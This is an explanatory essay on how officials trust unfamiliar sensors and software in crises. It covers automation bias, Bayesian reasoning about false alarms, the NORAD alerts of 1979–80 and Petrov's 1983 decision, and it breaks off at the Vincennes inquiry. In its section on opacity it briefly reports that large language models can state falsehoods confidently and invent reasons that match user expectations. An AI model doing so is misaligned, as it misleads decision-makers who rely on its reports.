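# Trust in Unfamiliar Technology During Crises: When Officials Cannot Easily Understand or Check the Data

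## Why new sensing and processing technology is hard to trust in a crisis

In a crisis, officials must act, often quickly, on reports, alerts, classifications or summaries that come wholly or partly from sensors and software. They can go wrong by believing a false alarm or by dismissing a true warning. The risk of either mistake depends on how reliable the technology is and on how much officials know about its reliability, which is usually little when the technology is new.

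Much of this information serves situational awareness, the knowledge of what is happening around one's forces or country. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, examines how new technology changes that knowledge in crises between nuclear-armed states. Its definition of situational awareness includes the ability to tell actual attacks from false alarms. The researchers suspected that better awareness might no longer make conflict less likely and crises easier to manage, despite the long-held assumption that it does. One reason was that conventional and nuclear warning increasingly draw on the same capabilities.

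### From the sensor to the official

In a hypothetical case, a satellite watching a missile field with an infrared sensor detects a sudden bright patch near dawn. The sensor has recorded only radiation at certain wavelengths, from one angle, over a few seconds. A rocket's exhaust, a fire, or sunlight striking high cloud could produce that patch, and the recording alone may not be enough to tell which one did.

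Software then subtracts the expected background from the signal, compares what is left with a threshold and passes on only what exceeds it. Engineers chose that threshold months or years earlier, balancing the risk of missing launches if it was too high against the risk of false alarms if it was too low. The software may also match the patch against stored patterns and attach a label such as "probable launch". From then on, people work with the label and do not see the raw signal, how narrowly it passed the threshold, or the weaker signals that the software discarded.

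The label appears on the analyst's screen beside others from radar, intercepted communications or other satellites. Combining sources can introduce errors of its own. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) examined military decision-support systems, which are programs that advise a person who keeps the decision. It pointed out that one platform can flood the data stream with readings from a single sensor in one area, so that people and computers alike give it too much weight. Five symbols on a map may look like five pieces of evidence when all five come from one instrument. Some adversaries also hide well or use deception, which skews the picture in ways the display may not show. A good analyst allows for some of this when writing a judgement, but often cannot supply a measured error rate for the software.

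The briefing simplifies the judgement further. Broniatowski (2019), in *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise*, argued that people decide mainly on the gist of an analysis, a simple categorical meaning such as "attack" or "no attack", and much less on its details. He wanted briefers to get the gist from subject experts and explicitly link each detail to it. In his main example, retold by FABBS (2019), a federation of behavioural-science associations, US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq had tried to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes of a specific dimension and thickness. They wrongly concluded that Saddam Hussein was trying to start enriching uranium. The error arose partly because policymakers received recommendations without the proper context. Only someone with the right engineering knowledge could judge what the tubes' exact measurements meant.

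People who pass on a report also tend to repeat its main claim and forget to mention how reliable it was. Some experts deliberately leave out their uncertainty because they think stating it explicitly would convey more precision than they have, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff wrote in *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Unless experts explain how strong or weak the evidence is, he wrote, decision-makers have to guess. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012), which draws on nearly 400 declassified US National Intelligence Estimates, found a tendency in the theory and practice of intelligence to try to eliminate or reduce uncertainty when it would often be better to assess it.

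An official hears that a satellite has detected a launch. Even if this accurately summarises the briefing, the official cannot tell from it what detection threshold was used, what else could explain the signal, or how often the system is wrong. Asking helps only if someone who processed the data or passed it on knows the answer.

### Trust that is too high or too low

People fall back on trust because nobody can check everything. In *Trust in automation*, a widely used review from 2004, Lee and See treated trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose. They distinguished trust from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is no time to switch it on. In their account, trust matters most when a system is too complex for its users to understand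 fully and written procedures do not fit the situation. Both conditions are present when new sensors are used in a crisis.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the source is right in the situation at hand. A person who trusts a sensor equally in clear weather and in a storm may judge its reliability correctly on average but badly misjudge it in the storm. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large changes in what the machine can do produce only small changes in how much people trust it.

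Automation bias is "the tendency to over-rely on automation" (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, *Automation bias*, 2011), which means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong guidance from the machine, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In one case that Lee and See cite, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned undetected. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

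Expertise only partly protects people from trusting wrong advice. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system. The experimenters made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The system was simulated, so these results don't estimate error rates in a working hospital, but they do show trained people abandoning correct readings after a short run of good advice.

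Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject a machine's output even though it is at least as reliable as the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named the behaviour and illustrated it with a commute. Drivers shrug off the mistake when they pick a slow detour themselves, but many stop trusting a GPS that picks the same detour. In the paper's five studies, participants chose whether to tie a small cash bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. Of the 741 participants who first watched both forecast, 610 saw the model do better. Participants in that group were still among the least likely to bet on the model, because they had also seen it err. The participants were students and online workers playing for a few dollars, so their situation was very different from that of officials in a crisis. The mechanism should still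 worry anyone who introduces a new warning system, because its users will eventually see it make a mistake.

A system's good record can also increase automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. People who use a machine that is nearly always right get little practice catching its mistakes.

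All these terms assume that the machine's reliability is known. An observer can call trust too high or too low only by comparing it with how often the machine is right. With a new system, it may be that nobody knows this, in which case even a careful official has nothing to calibrate their trust against.

### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when its user cannot see how it reached its output. Opacity can come from secrecy, technical complexity or machine learning, and the remedy differs in each case.

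Sometimes officials cannot learn how a system works because the people who know keep it secret. An intelligence service may hide how a sensor works because an adversary who understood the method could defeat it, and a company may guard its code as a trade secret. A security clearance or a contract clause can remove this obstacle if someone arranges it before the crisis.

Technical complexity remains a problem even when every document is available, because officials lack the training or the time to read them. A large warning system may combine code that several contractors wrote over decades, and perhaps no single engineer understands all of it. It helps to have an adviser who has studied the system beforehand and can answer questions in plain language.

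Machine learning remains partly opaque even to experts with security clearance. In ordinary programming, a person writes the rule, for example that an alarm should sound if a heat source exceeds a certain brightness and moves upward. In machine learning, engineers supply examples with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of internal numbers until the system's outputs fit the examples. Those numbers act as a rule for turning each input into an output, but nobody wrote that rule or can state it. The system's makers can print out every number and still be unable to explain why it labeled a particular patch of heat "missile".

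Developers have tried to help by adding explanations to the output. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and found that explanations often made systems more acceptable to users without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Large language models, which are AI systems that learn from text and write fluent answers, worsen the problem. Probasco and colleagues warn that such models can state falsehoods confidently and invent reasons for a recommendation that match the user's expectations rather than the actual computation. Fluent prose is thus poor evidence of sound analysis, as a false report about a Chinese ship showed in 2026.

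### Why a learned system fails on unfamiliar events

People who cannot inspect the rule a learned system uses can still test it. They therefore have to judge the system mostly by its past performance, and the record of that performance covers only the conditions in which it was collected.

Training rewards any pattern that separates the examples correctly, even if the pattern has nothing to do with the object or event the system is meant to detect. If all the training images of missile launches show clear skies, the system may come to depend partly on the clear sky, and tests on similar images will not reveal this. When it then sees a launch through broken cloud, it will still produce one of its usual labels unless its designers gave it a way to abstain. It may also give that label a high confidence score, because the score is calculated from numbers fitted to the same clear-sky images.

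Probasco and colleagues give an example from research on finding flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on pictures of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks very different. A model can also become less reliable in one place over time. Models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when COVID changed people's habits. Operators cannot always see the performance drop.

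A system's good record on ordinary cases can be dangerous because it leads people to accept the system's answer in an unusual one. The medical paper *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how this might happen in a clinic. A usually reliable system meets a case unlike its training data and wrongly but confidently predicts that a tumour is unlikely to be malignant, and a busy doctor stops looking for alternatives. An attack is also an unusual case, because warning systems operate almost entirely in peacetime and an adversary preparing a surprise will try to make it look unlike anything in past data.

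### What an alarm is worth

Even a sensor that everyone understands leaves the official with a calculation to do. The accuracy of a sensor is one number and the chance that its alarm is true is another, and the second depends heavily on the base rate, which is how likely the event was before the warning arrived. Bayes' rule connects them. In words: the chance of an attack, given an alarm, equals the chance of a true alarm divided by the chance of any alarm, true or false. In symbols, with A for an attack and W for a warning:

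P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) / [P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | not A) × P(not A)]

Here P(A) is the base rate, P(W | A) is the share of attacks that the sensor detects, and P(W | not A) is its false-alarm rate.

In an invented example, a sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 days without an attack. In calm times, the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in a million. Ten million such days would bring, on average, 10 attacks, of which the sensor would catch about 9.9, and about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean about a 1% chance of attack. In a severe crisis, the daily chance of an attack might be 1 in 1,000. Ten million such days would bring, on average, 10,000 attacks, with about 9,900 true alarms and 999 false ones, so an alarm would mean about a 91% chance of attack.

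The sensor is identical in both cases. The answer moved from 1% to 91% because of a political judgement about the adversary, which no engineer can supply. A Soviet officer in 1983 had to weigh a missile alarm in the same way.

Now suppose the technology is new, so nobody is sure of its false-alarm rate. The rate might be as low as 1 in 100,000 or as high as 1 in 1,000. The table shows the chance that an alarm signals a real attack.

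| Chance of attack that day | False alarms: 1 in 100,000 days | 1 in 10,000 days | 1 in 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

In the crisis row, the probability that the same alarm is correct ranges from about 50 percent to near certainty. Even an official who reasons perfectly and agrees with every colleague about the adversary faces that whole range, because one fact about the machine is unknown.

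Economists call this problem model uncertainty. *Real and assumed information* (Augenblick, 2025) describes a person who sees a signal without knowing how it relates to the truth. The textbook solution is to list every possible relationship, judge how likely each one is and average the answers. Suppose the official thinks the three false-alarm rates in the table are equally likely before the alarm sounds. The average for the crisis row is then about 73%, not the 80% that comes from weighting 99, 91 and 50 equally, because a sensor with a high false-alarm rate sounds more often, so the alarm is itself evidence that the rate is high. Few people would see that unaided, and Augenblick doubts that people can carry out the full procedure even in simple problems. The single figure of 73% also doesn't show how much it depends on a guess about the sensor.

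### Time, stakes and the shortage of past cases

CSIS's *The Way Ahead* describes decision-makers who must handle enormous amounts of information from "potentially unfamiliar sources and on compressed timeframes". Short deadlines leave them no time to check the data by calling the engineer, looking at the raw signal or waiting for a second satellite to pass. They also push people to rely on automation. Earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti summarise linked time pressure and mental overload to automation bias, and found that people are more likely to trust an output unduly when it is harder to verify. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), similarly found that people monitor automation less well when several tasks compete for their attention, as happens in most command centres during an emergency.

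Working in a group does not automatically correct an individual's mistakes. European Leadership Network (2026), a security-policy organisation, ran a workshop where military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through a simulated nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. They discussed how group dynamics, ambiguity and machine outputs shape judgement under pressure. Such a workshop can identify ways people and software might mislead each other, but it cannot measure how often this happens.

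High stakes change how much certainty an official needs before acting. One standard way to set the threshold is to compare the harm of acting on a false alarm with the harm of ignoring a real attack. If acting on a false alarm is one-ninth as bad as ignoring a real attack, as it might be for sending crews to their stations, action makes sense once the chance of attack passes 10%. Every figure in the crisis row is above 10%, so the official can act without knowing the false-alarm rate. If acting on a false alarm is three times as bad, as it might be for an irreversible strike, the threshold rises to 75%. The crisis row runs from 50% to 99%, so whether the strike is justified depends on the unfamiliar sensor's unknown false-alarm rate. These ratios are hypothetical, like the sensor, but they illustrate why unfamiliarity does the most harm in the gravest decisions.

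Officials who cannot easily check a technology's data would normally rely on experience, but they have very little experience of rare events. Probasco and colleagues observe that weather forecasters have vast stores of measurements from the same atmosphere they are trying to predict, yet reliable forecasts still extend only about a week ahead. They put the number of past uprisings in the hundreds at most, and surprise attacks on nuclear-armed states are far rarer. Engineers can simulate a missile's flight because they know the physics and can check the results with test launches, but they have no such check on a simulation of what a frightened government will do.

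A year without false alarms is weak evidence that a sensor is reliable. The invented sensor with the worst rate, one false alarm in 1,000 days, would have about a 69% chance of getting through its first year without one, so a clean first year barely distinguishes it from a sensor a hundred times better. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 days, an operator would need about 30,000 days without a false alarm, or 82 years. Testing many units at once or replaying old recordings shortens the wait, but most of those recordings come from peacetime. In a crisis, aircraft scatter, ships put to sea, and adversaries jam and bluff, so the peacetime false-alarm rate may no longer apply.

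## False alarms from missile-warning systems, 1979 to 1983

American missile-warning crews routinely handled alarms in 1979 when there was no attack. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 1,544 conferences that year about harmless signals or adjustments to the sensors, and 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. Crews therefore had plenty of practice with the sensors' usual mistakes. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in *False Missile Alerts* (1980) that duty officers also quickly dismissed most of about 50 to 60 Soviet test launches, because the missiles generally flew in directions that posed no threat.

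Errors that began inside the warning computers were much less familiar. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command that ran the warning centre, thought that computer and communications faults might produce false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of such faults before June 1980. The most serious American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from errors of this kind.

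### How the American system checked a warning

The United States relied on infrared satellites to detect the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch, and on ground radars to then track the missile once it came into view. Hart and Goldwater called this "dual phenomenology", meaning detection of two different physical effects, and considered it a critical feature of the design. A heat source on the ground may trigger an infrared sensor, but it will not also produce a radar track of an object flying towards America. Checking took time, however, and a missile from the Soviet Union would arrive in about 30 minutes. One from a submarine could arrive much sooner.

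Four command posts received the warning data: NORAD's, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado; the Nebraska post of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and the newest coastal radars, Pave Paws, sent their data directly to all four. Every other radar sent its data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results. So an officer at SAC could see a submarine launch on two displays, one fed directly by the sensors and one by NORAD's computers.

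Officers who saw something worrying held a missile display conference by telephone. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have added the president, but by October 1980 nobody had called one.

US officials held a threat assessment conference call on 3 October 1979 after one of three radars on the West Coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had in fact picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. William Odom, a military aide in the White House, was on the call and described it the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979).

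### The test data of 9 November 1979

Early on 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed the Soviet Union attacking with 1,400 ballistic missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. The display was showing a test scenario that had somehow entered the live warning system, and it was convincing because its designers had meant it to resemble a real attack. Wright (2015) wrote in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that operators saw unmistakable signs of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

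Officers had reason to doubt the warning because the sensors did not support it. Brown described the sequence to Carter in a report preserved in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and in the Pentagon saw that the data they received directly did not match NORAD's display. NORAD's own staff began to notice inconsistencies after about a minute. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 approaching.

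The Pentagon's deputy director for operations had meanwhile called a threat assessment conference, which judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. *November 9, 1979*, from the Air Force Historical Foundation, gives slightly different timings, with three minutes of test data and eight minutes until NORAD said it was confident that no attack was under way. The two timings may refer to different decisions.

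By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), and the airborne command post, a Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war, had taken off without the president or the defense secretary. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown's version is probably more accurate. He had an interest in reassuring the president, and even supplied talking points for Congress and the press, but he was writing a secret report within two weeks of the event, and Carter could have checked it with the commanders.

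The alarm also caused diplomatic friction. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders about the warning at the time. In its official reply, the American government called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply was insulting. He told colleagues that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

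Investigators never fully explained the failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, an account the archive calls a distortion. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the precise failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

Brown had nevertheless assured Carter that the possibility of a repeat "has been eliminated", because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without advance warning. Less than four months after the alarm, test data again went out as real, on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that on 5 March 1980 the computer of a radar still undergoing trials treated a simulated target as real. The next day an operator in Australia set a switch to the wrong position. Everyone involved knew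 that a test was in progress, so they recognised both errors at once and no forces reacted. The requirement for advance warning had not, however, stopped test data from entering the live system.

A separate test computer would have kept the scenario out of the live system. NORAD had recommended one before November 1979, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. They paid $16 million for one afterwards, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

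### The failed chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, whose officers had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller ordered all the alert crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut down the engines but stayed aboard. Soon afterward, the display showed land-based Soviet missiles on their way. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

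Hart and Goldwater learned from interviews that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The officers explained that none of the sensors had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. In November 1979, by contrast, the attack shown on the displays had been plausible, and only the sensor data had contradicted it.

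Some aircraft moved because of the procedures for handling the alarm. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference also required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off, and the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. The president's airborne command post in Maryland had taxied into position before the duty officer held it there, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, sent to Brown. The incident lasted about 30 minutes, Brown wrote in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

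NORAD still did not know the cause, so its engineers set up the computers as they had been on 3 June and waited for the error to return. At 3:38 p.m. on 6 June it did, and false missiles again appeared on the live screens at SAC and in the Pentagon. A program NORAD had installed to recognise a repeat did not immediately do so, and bomber crews started their engines again. Odom reported that day in *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) that this time officers resolved the alarm without a threat assessment conference and the president's airborne command post did not move.

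The investigators traced the fault to a chip in a multiplexer, a device that assembled NORAD's outgoing messages. To confirm that the lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so a count of 000 missiles could become 002 or 200.

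NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so its officers could not see what SAC was seeing. Their own screens correctly showed no attack, and they learned of the false warning when SAC called.

GAO partly blamed the software, which did not adequately check outgoing warnings. NORAD later added such a check, installed a display of what it was transmitting and replaced the mock warnings with ordinary test messages. These changes would catch a corrupted message whichever part had failed, which was useful because there was still some doubt that the chip was the cause. A contractor's analysis had identified it as the cause, but Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again, a sentence Carter marked with an exclamation mark.

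### The telephone call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about these alarms, retold in the memoirs of Robert Gates, later CIA director and defense secretary, shows how a warning appeared to an official far from the sensors. Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. and reported that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski told him to make sure the Strategic Air Command was launching its planes, and said he would wait for confirmation before calling President Carter. In a second call, Odom raised the number to 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

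Historians disagree about the date of the calls. The National Security Archive's 2012 account puts them on 9 November 1979, while Kimball and the Union of Concerned Scientists, in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, put them on 3 June 1980. June seems more likely. The June alarm began a little before 3 a.m. in Washington, and a chip that wrote 2s over zeros could easily have produced 2,200. A National Security Archive headline quotes Odom on the June conference call: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". But Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits only the November alarm, and the chip could not have produced the 5 in 250, so he may have merged the two alarms.

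On either date, Brzezinski knew only how many missiles had been reported. The officers who rejected the alarm within minutes could see that the sensors had detected none, but he was the last to learn this. He was right to wait for confirmation, although by this account he was already convinced that the United States had to strike back.

### How close the American alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater insisted that the June alarms did not bring the United States close to starting a nuclear war. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions can be accurate, because the senators meant a nuclear launch and GAO meant the forces' reactions in general. Nobody called the conference that would have included the president, and the forces could reverse every step they took. SAC's instructions told the duty officer to alert the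 crews at any indication of attack, because starting a bomber's engines may save the aircraft in a real attack and does little harm in a false alarm.

Such precautions are riskier if the other side can see them. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might read an American alert as preparation for an attack and respond in kind. An unnamed official said only that he hoped the Soviet Union had the same safeguards.

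According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same errors could have ended worse if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the false alarm, or if a political crisis had made officers more willing to believe it. Such a coincidence was unlikely for any one alarm. If the 78 possible threats of 1979 had arrived at random times, the chance of one beginning in a given half-hour would have been about 1 in 225. A political crisis was the greater danger because it would make every alarm more believable while it lasted.

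Hart and Goldwater also worried that crews might dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. They found that some confusion persisted after the command posts had recognised the data as false, and asked whether the same crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. After tracing one missile warning to a computer fault, crews have good reason to doubt the next one.

### What a second sensor adds

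Bayes' rule also shows how much a second sensor helps. In the previous section's crisis, one alarm from the hypothetical sensor raised the chance of an attack that day from 1 in 1,000 to 91%, or odds of about 9.9 to 1.

Now suppose that a sensor of a different kind, with the same error rates, is watching and stays silent. It would be silent on only 1% of days with an attack, but on 99.99% of days without one. Its silence therefore divides the odds by about 100, which leaves a 9% chance of attack:

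(0.001 × 0.99 × 0.01) / [(0.001 × 0.99 × 0.01) + (0.999 × 0.0001 × 0.9999)] ≈ 0.09

Nine percent is far too low to justify an irreversible strike, but a cautious commander might still send crews to their aircraft.

Multiplying the error rates in this way is valid only if the two sensors fail independently. A satellite and a radar come close to that, because sunlight that triggers a false reading in an infrared sensor does not affect a radar. Two displays fed through one multiplexer do not fail independently, because a fault in the multiplexer can send the same false attack warning to both. When that happens, the second display gives the officer no new information.

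| What the official sees | Chance of attack in a crisis (1 in 1,000 that day) | Chance of attack in calm times (1 in 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, nothing yet from a second sensor | 91% | 1% |
| One alarm, one independent sensor silent | 9% | 0.01% |
| Alarms from two independent sensors | 99.999% | 99% |
| The same false or true alarm on two displays fed through one component | 91% | 1% |

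Even a small shared weakness can make a double alarm much less reliable. Suppose 1 in 100 of each sensor's false alarms comes from a computer fault that sets off both, and the two sensors are otherwise independent. In calm times, a double alarm then means about a 49% chance of attack, compared with 99% if the sensors were fully independent. Separate causes very rarely produce two false alarms at once, so the shared fault accounts for nearly all false double alarms.

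Officials recognized the fault of June 1980 because a chip sent different numbers to different command posts. If the chip had sent the same false count everywhere, SAC and the Pentagon would have appeared to confirm each other, and only data from the sensors could have shown that the count was false. SAC could check the satellites and the Pave Paws radars directly, but the radars that would track missiles from the Soviet Union reported only through NORAD. For such an attack, only SAC's satellite data were independent of NORAD's computers.

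The two submarine-launch displays at SAC received data from the same sensors by different routes, so comparing them would expose an error in NORAD's computers but not one in the sensors. When the Oregon radar mistook a rocket body for a missile, for example, even a perfect direct feed would have carried the same mistake. Officers need a second kind of sensor to catch that kind of error. After June 1980, SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

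A second sensor's silence is evidence against an attack only if the sensor could have detected the attack by then. A radar cannot detect a missile that is still below its horizon. If there is only an even chance that the missiles would have come into view, the radar's silence lowers the probability of an attack in the crisis case from 91% to about 83%. If the radar is still silent a few minutes later, when the missiles should certainly be in view, the probability falls to 9%. A Soviet officer faced this timing problem in 1983.

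### Stanislav Petrov and the alarm of 26 September 1983

Records of the American alarms include memos that officials wrote within days. Most of what is known about the Soviet alarm comes from Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty that night, who spoke to journalists years later.

According to UPI (2019), Soviet satellites reported several launches of Minuteman missiles, the American land-based type. Petrov later gave the total as five. Ground radars had detected nothing. He decided the alarm was false, and knew he had been right when no missile appeared on radar or reached its target. The usual explanation is that the satellite system registered sunlight reflected from high cloud as rocket exhaust. Kimball says Petrov did not pass the alert on. In other accounts he telephoned his superiors and reported a malfunction, which would mean they learned of the alarm together with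 his judgement that it was false.

His strongest reason was the number of missiles. An American first strike would have to destroy the Soviet Union's ability to hit back, and five missiles could not do that. If only one real attack in 100 would start with so few missiles, while a false alarm from sunlight would usually show only a few, then seeing five divides the odds of a real attack by about 100, as much as a radar detecting nothing does in the invented example.

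The argument depended on how Petrov expected the Americans to attack. Soviet planners also feared a strike aimed only at the country's leaders, which would need far fewer missiles than one against all its nuclear forces. This kind of plausibility check would also have failed against NORAD's test scenario, which showed as many missiles as anyone would expect in a real attack.

Soviet radars could not detect missiles launched from the American plains until they rose above the horizon, so in the first minutes Petrov could infer almost nothing from the lack of radar confirmation. It became strong evidence of a false alarm only after the missiles should have come into view. He had to decide before then, so the small number of missiles reported must have mattered more to him at first.

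He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new. In the previous section's table, an alarm during a crisis had a 91% chance of being a real attack if false alarms occurred once in 10,000 days, and a 50% chance if they occurred once in 1,000. Distrust of the system alone would not have been enough to dismiss the alarm. With the higher false-alarm rate, the chance falls to about 1% if radar that should have detected the missiles shows nothing.

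Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false, but one correct judgement doesn't show that he trusted the system the right amount. An officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right that night, and every other night until a real attack. Petrov's reasons are better evidence of good judgement than the outcome, though he described them long after he knew the alarm was false.

### Whether Petrov prevented a war

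The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) includes the claim that the doubts of one officer, Petrov, stopped a Soviet retaliation. For this to be true, a report of a real attack from Petrov would have had to convince his superiors without radar confirmation, and the leadership would have had to order a launch before radar data could arrive.

Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that in 1983 senior figures in the Soviet leadership, armed forces and intelligence services feared a Western first strike, to varying degrees. Yuri Andropov had told his officers in 1981, when he headed the KGB, that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear attack, and by 1983 he led the country. People who think an attack is likely will believe a weaker warning and be less willing to wait for a second one.

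People who doubt that Petrov prevented a nuclear war say that his superiors would have waited for radar confirmation. A missile from the American interior would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet radars would have detected it well before it landed. Waiting would have left the leadership less time to decide, but acting at once would have meant starting a nuclear war because a new system had reported five missiles. Petrov's superiors would have known, as he did, how small the reported attack was. American officers had rejected the false attacks of November 1979 and June 1980 largely by checking the sensors, and there is no obvious reason to think Soviet generals would not have done the same.

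During the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that could launch a retaliatory strike if contact with the leaders was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding on Soviet territory. Perimeter is consistent with both views. Its designers clearly feared that a surprise attack would leave no time to respond, which is a motive for launching early. But once the system worked, the leaders could wait for better evidence, because retaliation no longer depended on their survival.

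Those who doubt that Petrov prevented a nuclear war have the better argument, because nobody has shown that his superiors would have believed the satellite data alone, or that the leadership would then have launched before the radar data arrived. His decision was still important. If his superiors had a 1 in 10 chance of believing the satellite data, and the leadership then had a 1 in 10 chance of launching before the radar data arrived, he removed a 1 in 100 chance of nuclear war. Both 1 in 10 figures are guesses, and better ones would require knowing what orders Soviet commanders had in 1983 for cases where the satellites showed an attack and the radars did not.

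## Two air-defence failures: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

American officers rejected the missile alarms of 1979 and 1980 after comparing their displays with data from several kinds of sensor. An air-defence crew may have only the instruments of one ship or missile battery, and only a minute or two to decide whether to fire. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Vincennes crew misread data that were mostly correct. The Patriot crews acted on the output of software that had wrongly classified friendly aircraft as missiles.

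### Seven minutes in the Strait of Hormuz

The US Navy had been escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf since 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired at the Vincennes's helicopter. At 10:13 local time, the cruiser and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on the boats. Four minutes later, Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes behind schedule. It left from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with military aircraft. The cruiser's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away, and about seven minutes later two missiles hit it. The captain, Will Rogers, had first heard of a possible air threat only about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire.

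The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and comments by his superiors. Fogarty could check the crew's memories against magnetic tapes from Aegis, the combat system that linked the ship's radar, computers and missiles. The tapes recorded, second by second, the data the system held on each aircraft and the buttons most console operators pressed. They did not cover the consoles of Rogers and two of his senior officers, so nobody can establish what those three had on their screens. The American military was investigating itself, but its main findings on altitude and transponder codes contradicted the crew's account, and witnesses on another ship, USS Sides, supported the tapes.

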